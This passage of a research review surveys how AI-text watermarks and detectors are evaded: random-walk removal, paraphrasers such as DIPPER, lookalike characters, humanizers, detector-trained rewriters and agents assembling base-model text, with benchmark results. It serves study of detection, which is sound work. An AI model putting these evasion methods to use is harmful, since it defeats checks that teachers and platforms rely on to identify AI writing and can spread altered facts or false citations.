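2. Check whether the new version answers the prompt at least as well as the original.
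3. Keep the change if it does, discard it if it doesn't, and repeat.

This is a random walk through the good answers to the prompt. If the walk lasts long enough, its endpoint no longer depends on its starting point. Since the evader also never uses the key, the final text is then independent of the key, and a detector flags it only at its false positive rate. A low false positive rate therefore guarantees that the walk has good unmarked answers to reach.

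The basic theorem gives the evader a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate, or 45% if ε is 10%. The rate is halved because the theorem assumes that the walk works only from answers of at least median quality. If it also works from worse answers, the success rate approaches 1 − ε.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. The evader must be able to judge quality accurately, and the walk must be able to reach all the good answers and lose its connection to the starting text in a practical number of steps. The theorem sets no fixed limit on that number, so it would still be true if the walk needed billions of steps, but it would be of little use to an evader.

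Zhang and colleagues defend the quality assumption by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one. For the assumption about the walk, they argue that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which would favour the evader. As an illustration, they imagine a prompt with an added arbitrary mathematical condition that only one good answer is likely to meet, which would leave the model no room for a watermark. But finding that answer could take an enormous search, so the example is weak evidence about real models.

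The evader in the theorem is weaker than the marked model. Someone with an unmarked model of equal quality doesn't need the walk, because they can get an answer from that model instead.

### Testing the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To test the walk, they generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, changed one of them step by step, and asked a language model which answer the result had come from. The walks ran for up to 1,000 steps when each step changed one word, and up to 100 when each step paraphrased the whole document. In 4,555 tests, one model identified the right starting text 98.8% of the time, and two stronger models resolved the rest. This means the walks were too short for the theorem to apply.

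However, an evader only needs to remove the watermark, not every trace of the original. A paraphrased story can keep the plot and characters that make it easy to match with its source, but lose the watermark in its word choices. In the removal tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the walk removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, even though the texts remained traceable.

They then tested automated quality judges on 795 edits that people had rated. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false detections. Its errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps. People reviewed a sample of the texts that had lost their watermarks and judged about 60% to be worse than the originals. The average success rate fell to 10.5% when only removals that preserved quality were counted.

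Results varied widely around the average. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review. The reviewers were ten volunteers, who saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and editing method. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Better judges would weaken this obstacle, but they wouldn't necessarily make the walk faster, and they wouldn't help if it can't reach some good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits, where the versions in between might be too muddled to pass any quality check. An evader could get around this by rewriting larger pieces at a time.

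*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a perfect quality judge for computer code is impossible even in theory, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it does what the prompt asked. This is a valid objection to applying the theorem to code, but it gives code watermarks little protection, because an evader only needs to check one program and ordinary software tests may be enough for that.

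### The coding limits

The random-walk argument covers every watermark but depends on debatable assumptions. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove a narrower limit that needs no assumptions about quality judges or computing power. It applies when an evader damages each symbol of the embedded signal independently. If each symbol has *q* possible values, no watermark with a low false positive rate can reliably survive changes to more than a share

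1 − 1/*q*

of the symbols. For bits, where *q* = 2, the limit is half.

In the proof, an evader replaces every bit with a fresh coin toss. This changes about half of the bits and leaves a random string with no connection to the original. A detector that may flag at most 1% of random strings therefore catches at most 1% of texts damaged in this way.

Detection is possible below the limit. Francati and colleagues prove this with a simple code that embeds the key itself as the signal, and the detector flags any string close enough to the key. With 1,000 bits, a random string differs from the key in about 500 places. If an evader flips each bit with a probability of 40%, the marked string differs in about 400. A detector that flags strings with fewer than 450 differences catches about 99.9% of the damaged strings and wrongly flags about 0.1% of random ones. This code isn't undetectable, because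 it uses the same signal every time.

The percentages refer to symbols in the embedded signal, and changing half the words of a text may damage more or less than half of those symbols. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a limit of 99.998%, but only if nearly every token is equally likely at each step. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, so Mazor and colleagues' limit of half is more relevant to it.

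Francati and colleagues also tried to reach the limit in practice, using an image watermark based on a pseudorandom code. Cropping 15 pixels from each side and resizing the image flipped close to half of the embedded bits, and the decoder failed in all of more than a thousand trials. In the example they analyse in detail, 48.07% of the 16,384 bits had flipped. Someone who knew the exact seed would still find about 316 more matching bits than expected by chance, which is nearly five standard deviations. But the decoder has to recover the seed, which is new for each image, and that requires a much closer match. The failure in that example was therefore due more to a weakness of the decoder than to the mathematical limit.

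## Controlled tests of detectors on disguised text

To measure how the detectors people use handle disguised text, which the mathematical limits don't show, researchers collect human and AI writing, alter it by a method chosen in advance, and count each detector's errors. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a model that rewords whole paragraphs, and trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. At its strongest setting, one pass of DIPPER cut DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 text from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a 1% false positive rate. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, then made such tests systematic with a public collection of more than 6 million texts, which they used to compare 12 detectors. The collection covers 11 AI models, 8 kinds of writing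 and 11 kinds of alteration, from British spelling to paraphrasing with DIPPER.

Dugan and colleagues also found that text can evade detectors without being rewritten. Users of open models can set a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. At a 5% false positive rate, the penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely token, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote with random sampling and a repetition penalty.

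### Paraphrases, synonyms and invisible characters

DIPPER is much less effective against some later detectors. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine freely available detectors on a sample of RAID. They set each threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Four of the nine show the range of results:

| Detector | AUROC before DIPPER | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
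|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |

Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker version of DetectGPT, RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphraser, and log-likelihood is the plain perplexity test.

Paraphrasing raised AUROC for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT but lowered their detection rate, so someone looking only at AUROC might conclude that it helps these detectors. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more uniform, which could explain both changes. AUROC would rise if the lowest-scoring AI texts moved up, away from the human range, and the detection rate would fall if some of the highest-scoring ones dropped below the strict threshold.

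Swapping words for synonyms hurt detectors that rely on word probabilities more than DIPPER did, because less likely synonyms remove much of what these detectors measure. The RAID version replaces about a fifth of the words, and it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Trained classifiers lost far less. Masrour and colleagues tested several detectors on the same kind of RAID text at a 5% false positive rate. Binoculars caught 43.5% of it, while their own classifier caught 96.2% even without training on humanized text. This may overstate the classifier's advantage, because they used some RAID data in training.

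Other disguises leave the page looking the same to a reader. An evader can insert invisible characters, or replace Latin letters with lookalikes such as the Cyrillic "а". Simple cleaning software can undo most of these changes. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), lookalike letters got 41% of AI texts past one classifier, and converting them back to Latin letters reduced that to 2%. Commercial detectors seem to catch such texts anyway. In *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 caught 99.6% of 496 English AI texts with invisible characters.

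The same characters can also cause detectors to flag human writing. Most tests alter only the AI texts, but Shill and Nandi altered the human ones too. When only the AI texts contained invisible characters, the log-likelihood detector's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When both sets contained them, it fell to 0.576, which is close to guessing. The detector had mostly been separating texts with invisible characters from texts without them. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, it flagged 98% of the altered human texts. This test inserted a character after every other letter, which few people would do, so the 98% figure is not an estimate of how often false accusations occur. But the results show that altering only the AI texts can make a detector look better.

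Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence based on meaning instead of style. The AI company stores everything its model writes and searches the archive for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. With 15 million stored texts, this method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages at a 1% false positive rate. The total variation bound doesn't apply, because the method uses information from the archive as well as the text. But it works only if the company keeps the archive and lets others search it, and an evader can switch to a model whose maker doesn't.

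### Commercial detectors and the false positive cap

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, product and restaurant reviews, and résumés. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length.

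With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's 0-to-1 scale, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% but missed 3% to 37%. The free detector, a classifier trained on GPT-2 text, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages.

Because each company uses its own scoring scale, a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compared the detectors under policy caps, their term for the highest false positive rate an institution will accept:

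| Detector | AI texts missed with a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Free classifier | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's result changes so abruptly because its scores were nearly all-or-nothing. About 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.7%) scored above 0.9. A 1% cap allows that many false positives, but a 0.5% cap allows at most nine. The 14 passages apparently shared the top score with most of the AI texts, so staying within the stricter cap meant flagging nothing.

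The cap makes comparisons fairer, but two features of the test make the results look more certain than they are. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, so a detector could exceed its cap on new text. Shill and Nandi avoided this by setting thresholds on half of their human texts and measuring errors on the other half. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a cap of 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000, but 1,992 passages are too few to test that cap. *IdeaLens* used a larger sample of human writing, 10,000 web pages from April 2019. Pangram 4 flagged none of them, so its true false-flag rate for pages of that kind is probably below about 0.03%.

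Jabarian and Imas then ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Across combinations of AI model and kind of writing, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages, and it missed none of the novel excerpts. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%. GPTZero had been nearly as accurate as Pangram on unaltered text but missed between 26% and 77%, so a detector's accuracy on unaltered AI text was a poor guide to its accuracy on humanized text.

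### What humanizers do to a text

StealthGPT is one of many such tools. Masrour and colleagues audited 19 of them for Pangram in early 2025, when two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store of custom chatbots were humanizers. Some humanizers were ordinary language models prompted to write like a person, and the auditors extracted the instructions from several of these. Others kept each sentence's structure and used a dictionary to replace individual words.

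The auditors read several samples from each tool and placed eight tools in the top quality tier, four in the middle and seven at the bottom. Top-tier tools preserved the tone and level of the original. Middle-tier tools kept the message but often reduced university-level prose to a middle-school level. Bottom-tier tools invented citations, inserted strings of question marks or produced incomprehensible sentences. GPT-4o's judgements of fluency matched this ranking. It chose the humanized version over the original in 26% of comparisons for the top tier, 15% for the middle and 3% for the bottom.

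Even the better humanizers can change what a text claims. Masrour and colleagues put StealthGPT in the top tier, but Jabarian and Imas's paper includes an example in which it altered a passage recommending respectful terms for people with dwarfism. StealthGPT's version attributed the advice to "The Council of Mayo Clinic in 2017", a false authority that the original had not mentioned. A student who submitted such text might escape the detector but still lose marks, or be caught by a teacher who checked the reference.

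Humanized essays evaded many of the detectors that Masrour and colleagues tested. At a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 60.0%, and Binoculars' fell from 94.2% to 28.2%.

### Imitated style and elaborate vocabulary

An evader can also disguise a text while the model is writing it. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this against the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, all published before 2022. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted pieces.

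| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI passages missed, imitated scientific style | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The two AI passages in each pair shared a topic and a model, so the difference between them is good evidence that imitation itself helps text evade detection. Imitation is also easy for a student, who needs only a chatbot and a few old essays.

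Imitation worked far better in science than in fiction, where the miss rates were between 1% and 5%. Scientific papers follow strict conventions, which may leave fewer stylistic differences for a detector to use. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 out of 33. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

A larger study, described in the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), also used scientific writing. Patrick Traynor and colleagues took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before the release of ChatGPT and had language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran five popular commercial detectors on both sets. Depending on the detector, between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human papers were wrongly flagged, or from about three papers to more than 4,000. The detectors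 missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the AI papers.

Two of the five detectors performed well at first, but reliability fell sharply when the researchers asked the language models to use more complex vocabulary. Richer vocabulary should most affect detectors that rely on how predictable the text is, as in Liang and colleagues' 2023 experiment with non-native speakers' essays. The university's account doesn't give the size of the drop for each detector, so it doesn't show how well the best ones resist this tactic.

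The free detectors have a similar weakness. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven of them on unfamiliar models and kinds of writing, and found that moderate effort in prompting could significantly reduce detection.

### Human writing that a model has reworded

In the tests so far, an AI system wrote the text that the detectors were supposed to catch. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also tested text that a person wrote and a model reworded. They started with 1,800 human news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four small open models wrote a new text on the same topic, reworded that AI text, and separately reworded the human original. The rewording prompts asked the models to keep the meaning and change the wording and sentence structure. At a 1% false positive rate, the three strongest detectors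 flagged these shares:

| Detector | Direct AI text | AI text reworded by the same model | Human text reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Running AI text through the model a second time barely helped to hide it, but the detectors missed most of the human text that a model had reworded. This may be because the reworded text keeps the human author's choices about what to include and in what order. Perrone and Romano caution that the models also altered the human texts considerably more than the AI texts (0.60 compared with 0.35 on their measure of word-level changes, where 0 means no change).

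For a student's own draft, the low rates in the last column are failures only if the university bans AI polishing. But a student could also exploit them by asking a model to reword somebody else's article. A plagiarism checker that looks for matching phrases might miss the reworded article too.

Commercial detectors may treat such text differently. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 64% of AI-polished abstracts, a much higher share than any of the free detectors flagged in ARB. The two studies used different models, prompts and kinds of writing, so the gap can't be attributed to the detectors alone.

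Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 documents from an academic editing service, comparing each document before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores, and others gave them lower ones. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the detectors.

### Why the results differ

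Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of detector. Epoch AI found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 165 human scientific passages, while at least one detector in the Florida study flagged more than two-thirds of human papers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports a 76% false positive rate on academic text for a single free classifier, which misclassified formal writing as AI writing. These results are compatible because both good and bad detectors are on sale or free to download, so an average across all of them would not describe any of them well.

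The choice of threshold can reverse a conclusion about a detector. In Masrour and colleagues' tests on student essays, RADAR caught 71% of AI texts at its default threshold, but it also flagged 52% of human ones. When they adjusted the threshold to allow 5% false positives, it caught only 3% of AI texts. Epoch AI used each company's default verdict, which shows what ordinary customers get but doesn't separate a detector's ability to tell texts apart from the company's choice of how cautious to be about flagging text.

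Length matters because a short text contains less evidence. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but only because it began flagging short texts of every kind, including 61% of the human ones. Pangram did much better on the passages of under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's collection. Its false positive rate was at most 2.5% for any kind of writing, although it missed up to 7% of AI restaurant reviews, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages of that length. Results for 500-word passages are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on exam answers or social media posts.

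Researchers must also decide how to count verdicts between "human" and "AI". Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a document "mixed", and Epoch AI counted this as a miss because AI had written the whole passage. Counting "mixed" as a detection would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitated style from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The stricter count is fair for a test of accuracy, but the lower rates are closer to the share of AI-written essays that would escape a teacher who investigates every "mixed" label.

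These differences don't fully explain the sharpest conflict, which concerns humanizers. Pangram caught nearly all of StealthGPT's output in Jabarian and Imas's test but missed nearly all of Undetectable AI's in Karr and colleagues' study. The two studies used different humanizers, versions of Pangram and starting material. Jabarian and Imas humanized texts that AI had written from scratch, while Karr and colleagues humanized AI rewrites of human abstracts. ARB suggests that the starting material could matter a great deal. Training choices may also matter. In the 2025 audit, Masrour and colleagues trained their detector only on text from top-tier humanizers, because adding text from the others raised its false positive rate from about 3.5% to 6%. Undetectable AI was in the bottom tier, so a detector trained this way would have seen none of its output. Pangram has released new versions since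 then, and neither of the two Pangram tests separates these causes.

### After the test

Each of these tests ends before either side responds. An evader might keep revising, like the coding agent in Ren and colleagues' experiment, or train a humanizer against a particular detector, as Masrour and colleagues did with their own detector. Even a detector's near-perfect result on StealthGPT in 2025 is therefore not enough to predict how it would do against the tool's next version.

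Detector makers can update their products without notice, so Epoch AI recorded the exact version of each detector it tested, and the miss rates it measured may already be out of date. Once a disguise is public, a company can also add examples of it to its training data and then score well on that disguise without getting better at resisting new ones. To guard against this, Dugan and colleagues withheld the labels for 10% of the data in RAID, and their public leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately from the others.

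## Experiments in which detectors and evaders adapt to each other

Evaders had an early advantage in 2023, when Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser DIPPER hid most AI text from DetectGPT. Since then, researchers on each side have designed methods to beat the other side's latest ones. No single experiment covers the whole exchange, and most studies test one method against a fixed detector or humanizer, so an advantage in one study may not hold for other detectors or other kinds of text.

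### Training a rewriter on a detector's score

An evader can use a detector's scores to train a rewriting model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a program's better-scoring outputs more likely. The rewriter produces several versions of an AI text, and the detector scores each one. Suppose the detector puts the probability of AI authorship at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for four versions. The reward is one minus that probability, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, with an average of 0.4. Training then makes the last version more likely and the first two less likely. The third version's reward equals the average, so its likelihood stays roughly the same. Over many texts, the rewriter shifts towards phrasing that the detector misses.

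If a rewriter were rewarded only for evasion, it could succeed with text that has little to do with the original, so researchers also reward similarity in meaning. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum for average similarity. The next training step gives more weight to similarity when the rewriter falls below the minimum, and more to evasion when it is above. This rewriter got 72.5% of AI texts past the detector it had trained against, compared with 0.7% of unaltered texts. Without the minimum, it got 89.5% past. The 17-point gap is a rough measure of how much preserving meaning reduces evasion. It is probably an underestimate, because the minimum applies only to the average and the similarity measure doesn't check facts.

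All five detectors in that study were free research tools. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) included two commercial ones, Writer and Scribbr. Gu, Li and Hu trained a rewriter first on human passages paired with AI paraphrases of them, then on comparisons that ranked the human passage above a rewrite the detector had flagged. The rewriter evaded detection 92% of the time on average across five detectors, and 89% against the commercial pair. It is less than a hundredth of DIPPER's size, so the attack doesn't require much computing power. They did not test it against Pangram or GPTZero.

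Two other rewriters of this type did poorly when other researchers tested them. Isaac David and Arthur Gervais trained AuthorMist (2025) on scores from detectors' online services. In Wang and colleagues' test, it got only 5.9% of texts past their detector, against 3.0% for an ordinary paraphrase. With the threshold at a 1% false positive rate, the figures were 32.1% and 27.6%. Suraj Ranganath and Atharv Ramesh trained StealthRL (2026) on open detectors. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested the released model on GPTZero and Pangram and found that it did not usefully evade either. Both groups of testers were presenting a rival method, so they had little incentive to get the best out of these rewriters. Still, the results suggest that an evader who trains on one detector's scores will probably beat that detector but not necessarily others. Wang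 and colleagues do report that their own rewriter also weakened detectors it had not trained on, but all of those were open.

### Retraining, adversarial training and retrieval

Pangram's main defence has been to train on humanized text, as its researchers did in the *DAMAGE* study. They also ran human essays through the humanizers and kept the label "human" on them. Otherwise the detector might have learned to recognise the humanizers' quirks instead of the AI writing underneath. This precaution slightly raised the share of humanized AI essays the detector caught, from 96.8% to 98.3% at a 5% false positive rate.

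Masrour and colleagues then attacked their own detector. They collected humanized essays it had missed and trained GPT-4o to rewrite AI text in the same way. At its default threshold, the detector caught 93.2% of about 2,000 new essays rewritten by this model. It caught all of them at the threshold that allowed 5% false positives. The rewriting also lowered the essays' quality. A GPT-4o judge preferred the rewritten version to the original in only 14% of comparisons, about the same as for the middle tier of commercial humanizers.

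The detector was therefore clearly ahead after this round, but it had faced a fairly mild attack. The rewriter learned by imitating a fixed set of past successes, without the scores on its own attempts that reinforcement learning would have provided. The attack's designers also worked for the company that makes the detector.

In adversarial training, a detector and a paraphraser train together, and each learns from the other's mistakes. The best-known example is RADAR, a detector from 2023. Masrour and colleagues tested it at a 5% false positive rate. It caught about 62% of paraphrased texts and 63% of texts with swapped synonyms in the RAID collection, but missed nearly all the ordinary AI essays in their student collection. Training against a paraphraser may have made RADAR less sensitive to rewording, but it was still poor at detecting unfamiliar kinds of writing.

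A rewriter trained on style should find it harder to evade retrieval, the archive search that Krishna and colleagues proposed. But open models that run on the evader's own computer leave no company archive to search, and evaders built their next method on these models.

### Base models

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that text from some models passes as human-written without training against a detector. They had each model continue a passage from its first sentence. When a person had written that sentence, the detectors GPTZero and Pangram rated continuations by the base version of Llama-3-8B, an open model, as 96.7% and 98.8% likely to be human on average. For the assistant version of the same model, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap between the two versions was similar for Qwen3-8B, another open model, and when an AI system had written the first sentence.

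The two versions of Llama share most of their training, so the detectors can't have relied mainly on traits common to all language models. They seem to detect habits that post-training adds. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that post-training pushes models towards a dense style full of abstract nouns such as "destruction" and "consumption". Xu and colleagues also trained the assistant versions further on ordinary web text, with no detector involved, and this restored much of their human rating.

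A simpler explanation for part of the result is that Pangram had not trained on text from base models. Masrour and colleagues had deliberately left it out because it was of lower quality and few people used such models in practice. The detector may therefore have missed base-model text because it was missing from the training data, and not because it was indistinguishable from human writing. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, which had trained on several versions of one model, did well even on the base version. It is unsettled whether detectors could still do well as base models improve, which is part of the dispute over the mathematical limits of detection.

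Base models are poor at following instructions, so a student can't simply ask one for an essay. Xu and colleagues instead trained base models to rewrite existing AI text, using examples that paired AI paraphrases with the human originals the models had to recover. They then ran each text through the trained rewriter up to ten times. Both detectors rated the texts as more human after repeated passes, although training hadn't used detector scores. Of the older methods tested, only DIPPER still offered a useful combination of evading detection and preserving the text's meaning.

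The same method failed when Xu and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The rewrites kept their meaning, but both detectors soon classified them as AI-written. Xu and colleagues suspect that the service mixes in assistant-style training, but they could not verify this. Masrour and colleagues had also used OpenAI's service to train their attack on an assistant model, which may help explain why their detector withstood the attack so well.

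### Pangram's updates and the agent study

Pangram retrained its detector several times in 2026. The company said version 3.2, released in February, was better at detecting humanized text and text from Claude 4.6. For version 3.3, it reported a threefold improvement on its internal collection of text from models that users had told to evade detection. Version 4, released in the summer, is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). In Pangram's own tests, version 4 had a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 humanizers and about one false positive per 24,000 human documents.

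These updates only partly closed the gap that Xu and colleagues had found. In September, Dhingra and Pruthi tested Pangram 4 on 30 continuations from each of several base models (*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, 2026). It labelled ten of the 30 from Llama-3-8B as AI or mixed, but only one of the 30 from OLMo-2 32B, another open model. The company describes base-model text as outside the detector's scope.

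Pangram 4 did better against repeated rewriting. When Dhingra and Pruthi put short stories by Claude Opus 5 through ten passes of Xu and colleagues' rewriter, Pangram 4 still attributed 73% of the text to AI on average. The May study used different source texts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the update.

Dhingra and Pruthi then found a more effective way to use base models. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 planned each piece and prompted OLMo-2 to generate suitable passages. It assembled the piece mostly from those passages and the material the user supplied, and wrote only the connecting text. The table shows the results when the agent's target was to copy 90% of the text. "AI share" is the average share of the text that Pangram 4 attributed to AI. Quality is on a scale from 0 to 1, with a different measure for each task.

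| Task | AI share, agent alone | AI share, with base model | Quality, agent alone | Quality, with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 100% | 6% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Following exact instructions | 97% | 23% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Health questions | 100% | 66% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Answering from a document | 13% | 3% | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The average AI share fell from 77% to 24%, or from 99% to 32% without the document task, in which even the ordinary agent took most of its wording from the document. The evader had a large lead on stories but a much smaller one on health questions, where the agent had instructions to put accuracy before copying and could not find enough usable passages.

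The health results also show that base-model text does not always look human to a detector. When OLMo-2 answered health questions by itself, after seeing two answers by physicians, Pangram 4 attributed 85% of the text to AI, compared with 11% for stories. The detector may associate careful medical advice with AI assistants, whoever writes it. Or OLMo-2 may have learned this style from the small amount of AI-generated text in its training data.

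Pangram's retraining had still improved detection of the assembled texts. Version 3.3.2 labelled 11% of them as AI or mixed, while version 4 labelled 36%. The versions hardly differed on the agent's ordinary output, so the increase was largely confined to the assembled texts. Dhingra and Pruthi recommend that detector companies add base-model text to their training data. The September results apply only to these earlier versions. Pangram has since moved to version 4.1, which produced the reports discussed in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026).

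Retrieval would be of limited use against this attack. Claude's output is mostly pointers to passages stored on the user's computer, so an archive of that output would contain little of the finished text. To recover the rest, the provider would also have to store and search everything the agent had read. A cheaper variant, in which Claude writes out the copied passages itself, evaded Pangram just as well but would leave the full text in the archive.

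### The cost in meaning and accuracy

Rewriting can change facts even when the result reads well and scores high for preserved meaning. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle mentions criticism of London's Metropolitan Police in 2016. After ten passes through the rewriter, the date had become November 2018. Both detectors gave this version a 100% probability of being human-written, and GPT-5-nano, which judged how well the meaning was preserved, scored it 9 out of 10.

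Dhingra and Pruthi measured the damage on tasks with stricter requirements:

| Treatment of the agent's text | Answers fully supported by the document | Instructions followed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| DIPPER | 1.5% | 22% |
| Xu and colleagues' rewriter, 5 passes | 2.5% | 19% |
| The same rewriter, 10 passes | 0.5% | 18% |

These measures are strict, since an answer fails if even one sentence is unsupported. A reader might still find many of the rewritten answers useful. But someone who needs an accurate summary, or an essay that meets precise requirements, would have to check and repair the text after disguising it.

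Commercial humanizers cause similar problems in a single pass. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, used a program to check whether 11 of these tools preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. In October 2026, each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any.

Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wording rather than actual speech. Counting only numbers and names, the tools altered at least one in 11% to 58% of documents, and 10 of the 11 tools did so in more than a fifth. Each tool had only 20 suitable documents. The program that flagged changes raised some false alarms and could also miss errors, such as a correct number attached to the wrong thing.

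Tools that evaded detectors better did not reliably make more errors. WriteHuman altered details in 65% of documents, and seven commercial detectors gave its output an average 96% probability of being human-written. Undetectable AI altered details in 55%, but its output received an average probability of only 13%. Across all 11 tools, better evaders tended to preserve fewer details, but the tendency was too weak to rule out chance. Pangram, by contrast, has reported that its detector is more likely to catch humanized text the more fluent the text is. Both findings could be right, because fluency and accuracy are different qualities.

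Some rewriters preserve facts much better. An open humanizer in the same study kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in text from US federal agencies. Wang, Zhu and Chen also asked Jev, a general-purpose model, who had written each text. Jev caught 73% of AI drafts before humanizing and 57% after, at a 5% false positive rate. The same rewriting raised Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 8% to 20%. Rewriting that helps text evade one detector can therefore make it easier for another to catch, although neither detector would be accurate enough here to support an accusation.

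### What gave each side the advantage

Moving last helped in nearly every study, partly because researchers usually test a new method against an opponent that can't respond, and they publish when the method succeeds. The main exception is Masrour and colleagues' attack on their own detector, in which the evader moved last and still lost.

Access to the detector's score mattered less than the early work on reinforcement learning might suggest. Xu and colleagues' rewriter never used a detector's score. Dhingra and Pruthi's agent, working without a base model, could check each text with Pangram 4 up to 15 times, yet the average AI share fell only from 77% to 75%. By contrast, Ren and colleagues' agent, with feedback from Pangram, learned to evade it most of the time. That agent could refine one set of instructions over many abstracts, while Dhingra and Pruthi's had to work on each text separately.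 The two experiments also used different kinds of writing and probably different versions of the detector. Feedback seems most useful when the evader can apply what it learns to many texts, or can produce writing outside the usual assistant style.

Detector companies can also make feedback expensive. At list prices, scoring about 100,000 passages with Pangram would have cost Xu and colleagues about $5,000. Pangram 4 costs two to ten times as much as its predecessor, depending on document length, so the same number of checks might now cost $10,000 to $50,000. That is a serious obstacle to training a rewriter on Pangram's scores, but a student can still afford to check one essay a few times.

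Retraining works fastest against disguises that a detection company can easily sample. Undetectable AI may be an example. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram and GPTZero missed nearly all the text it had disguised, but by October the seven detectors on the public leaderboard mostly recognised its output. The leaderboard used different source texts and a different set of detectors, so retraining may not fully explain the change. Text from base models was harder to detect. About four months after Xu and colleagues' paper, Pangram 4 still missed nearly all the continuations from the largest ones. But evaders depend on developers to release such models, which leading companies now rarely do. Newer base models are also often trained on AI-generated data, which may make their text easier to detect.

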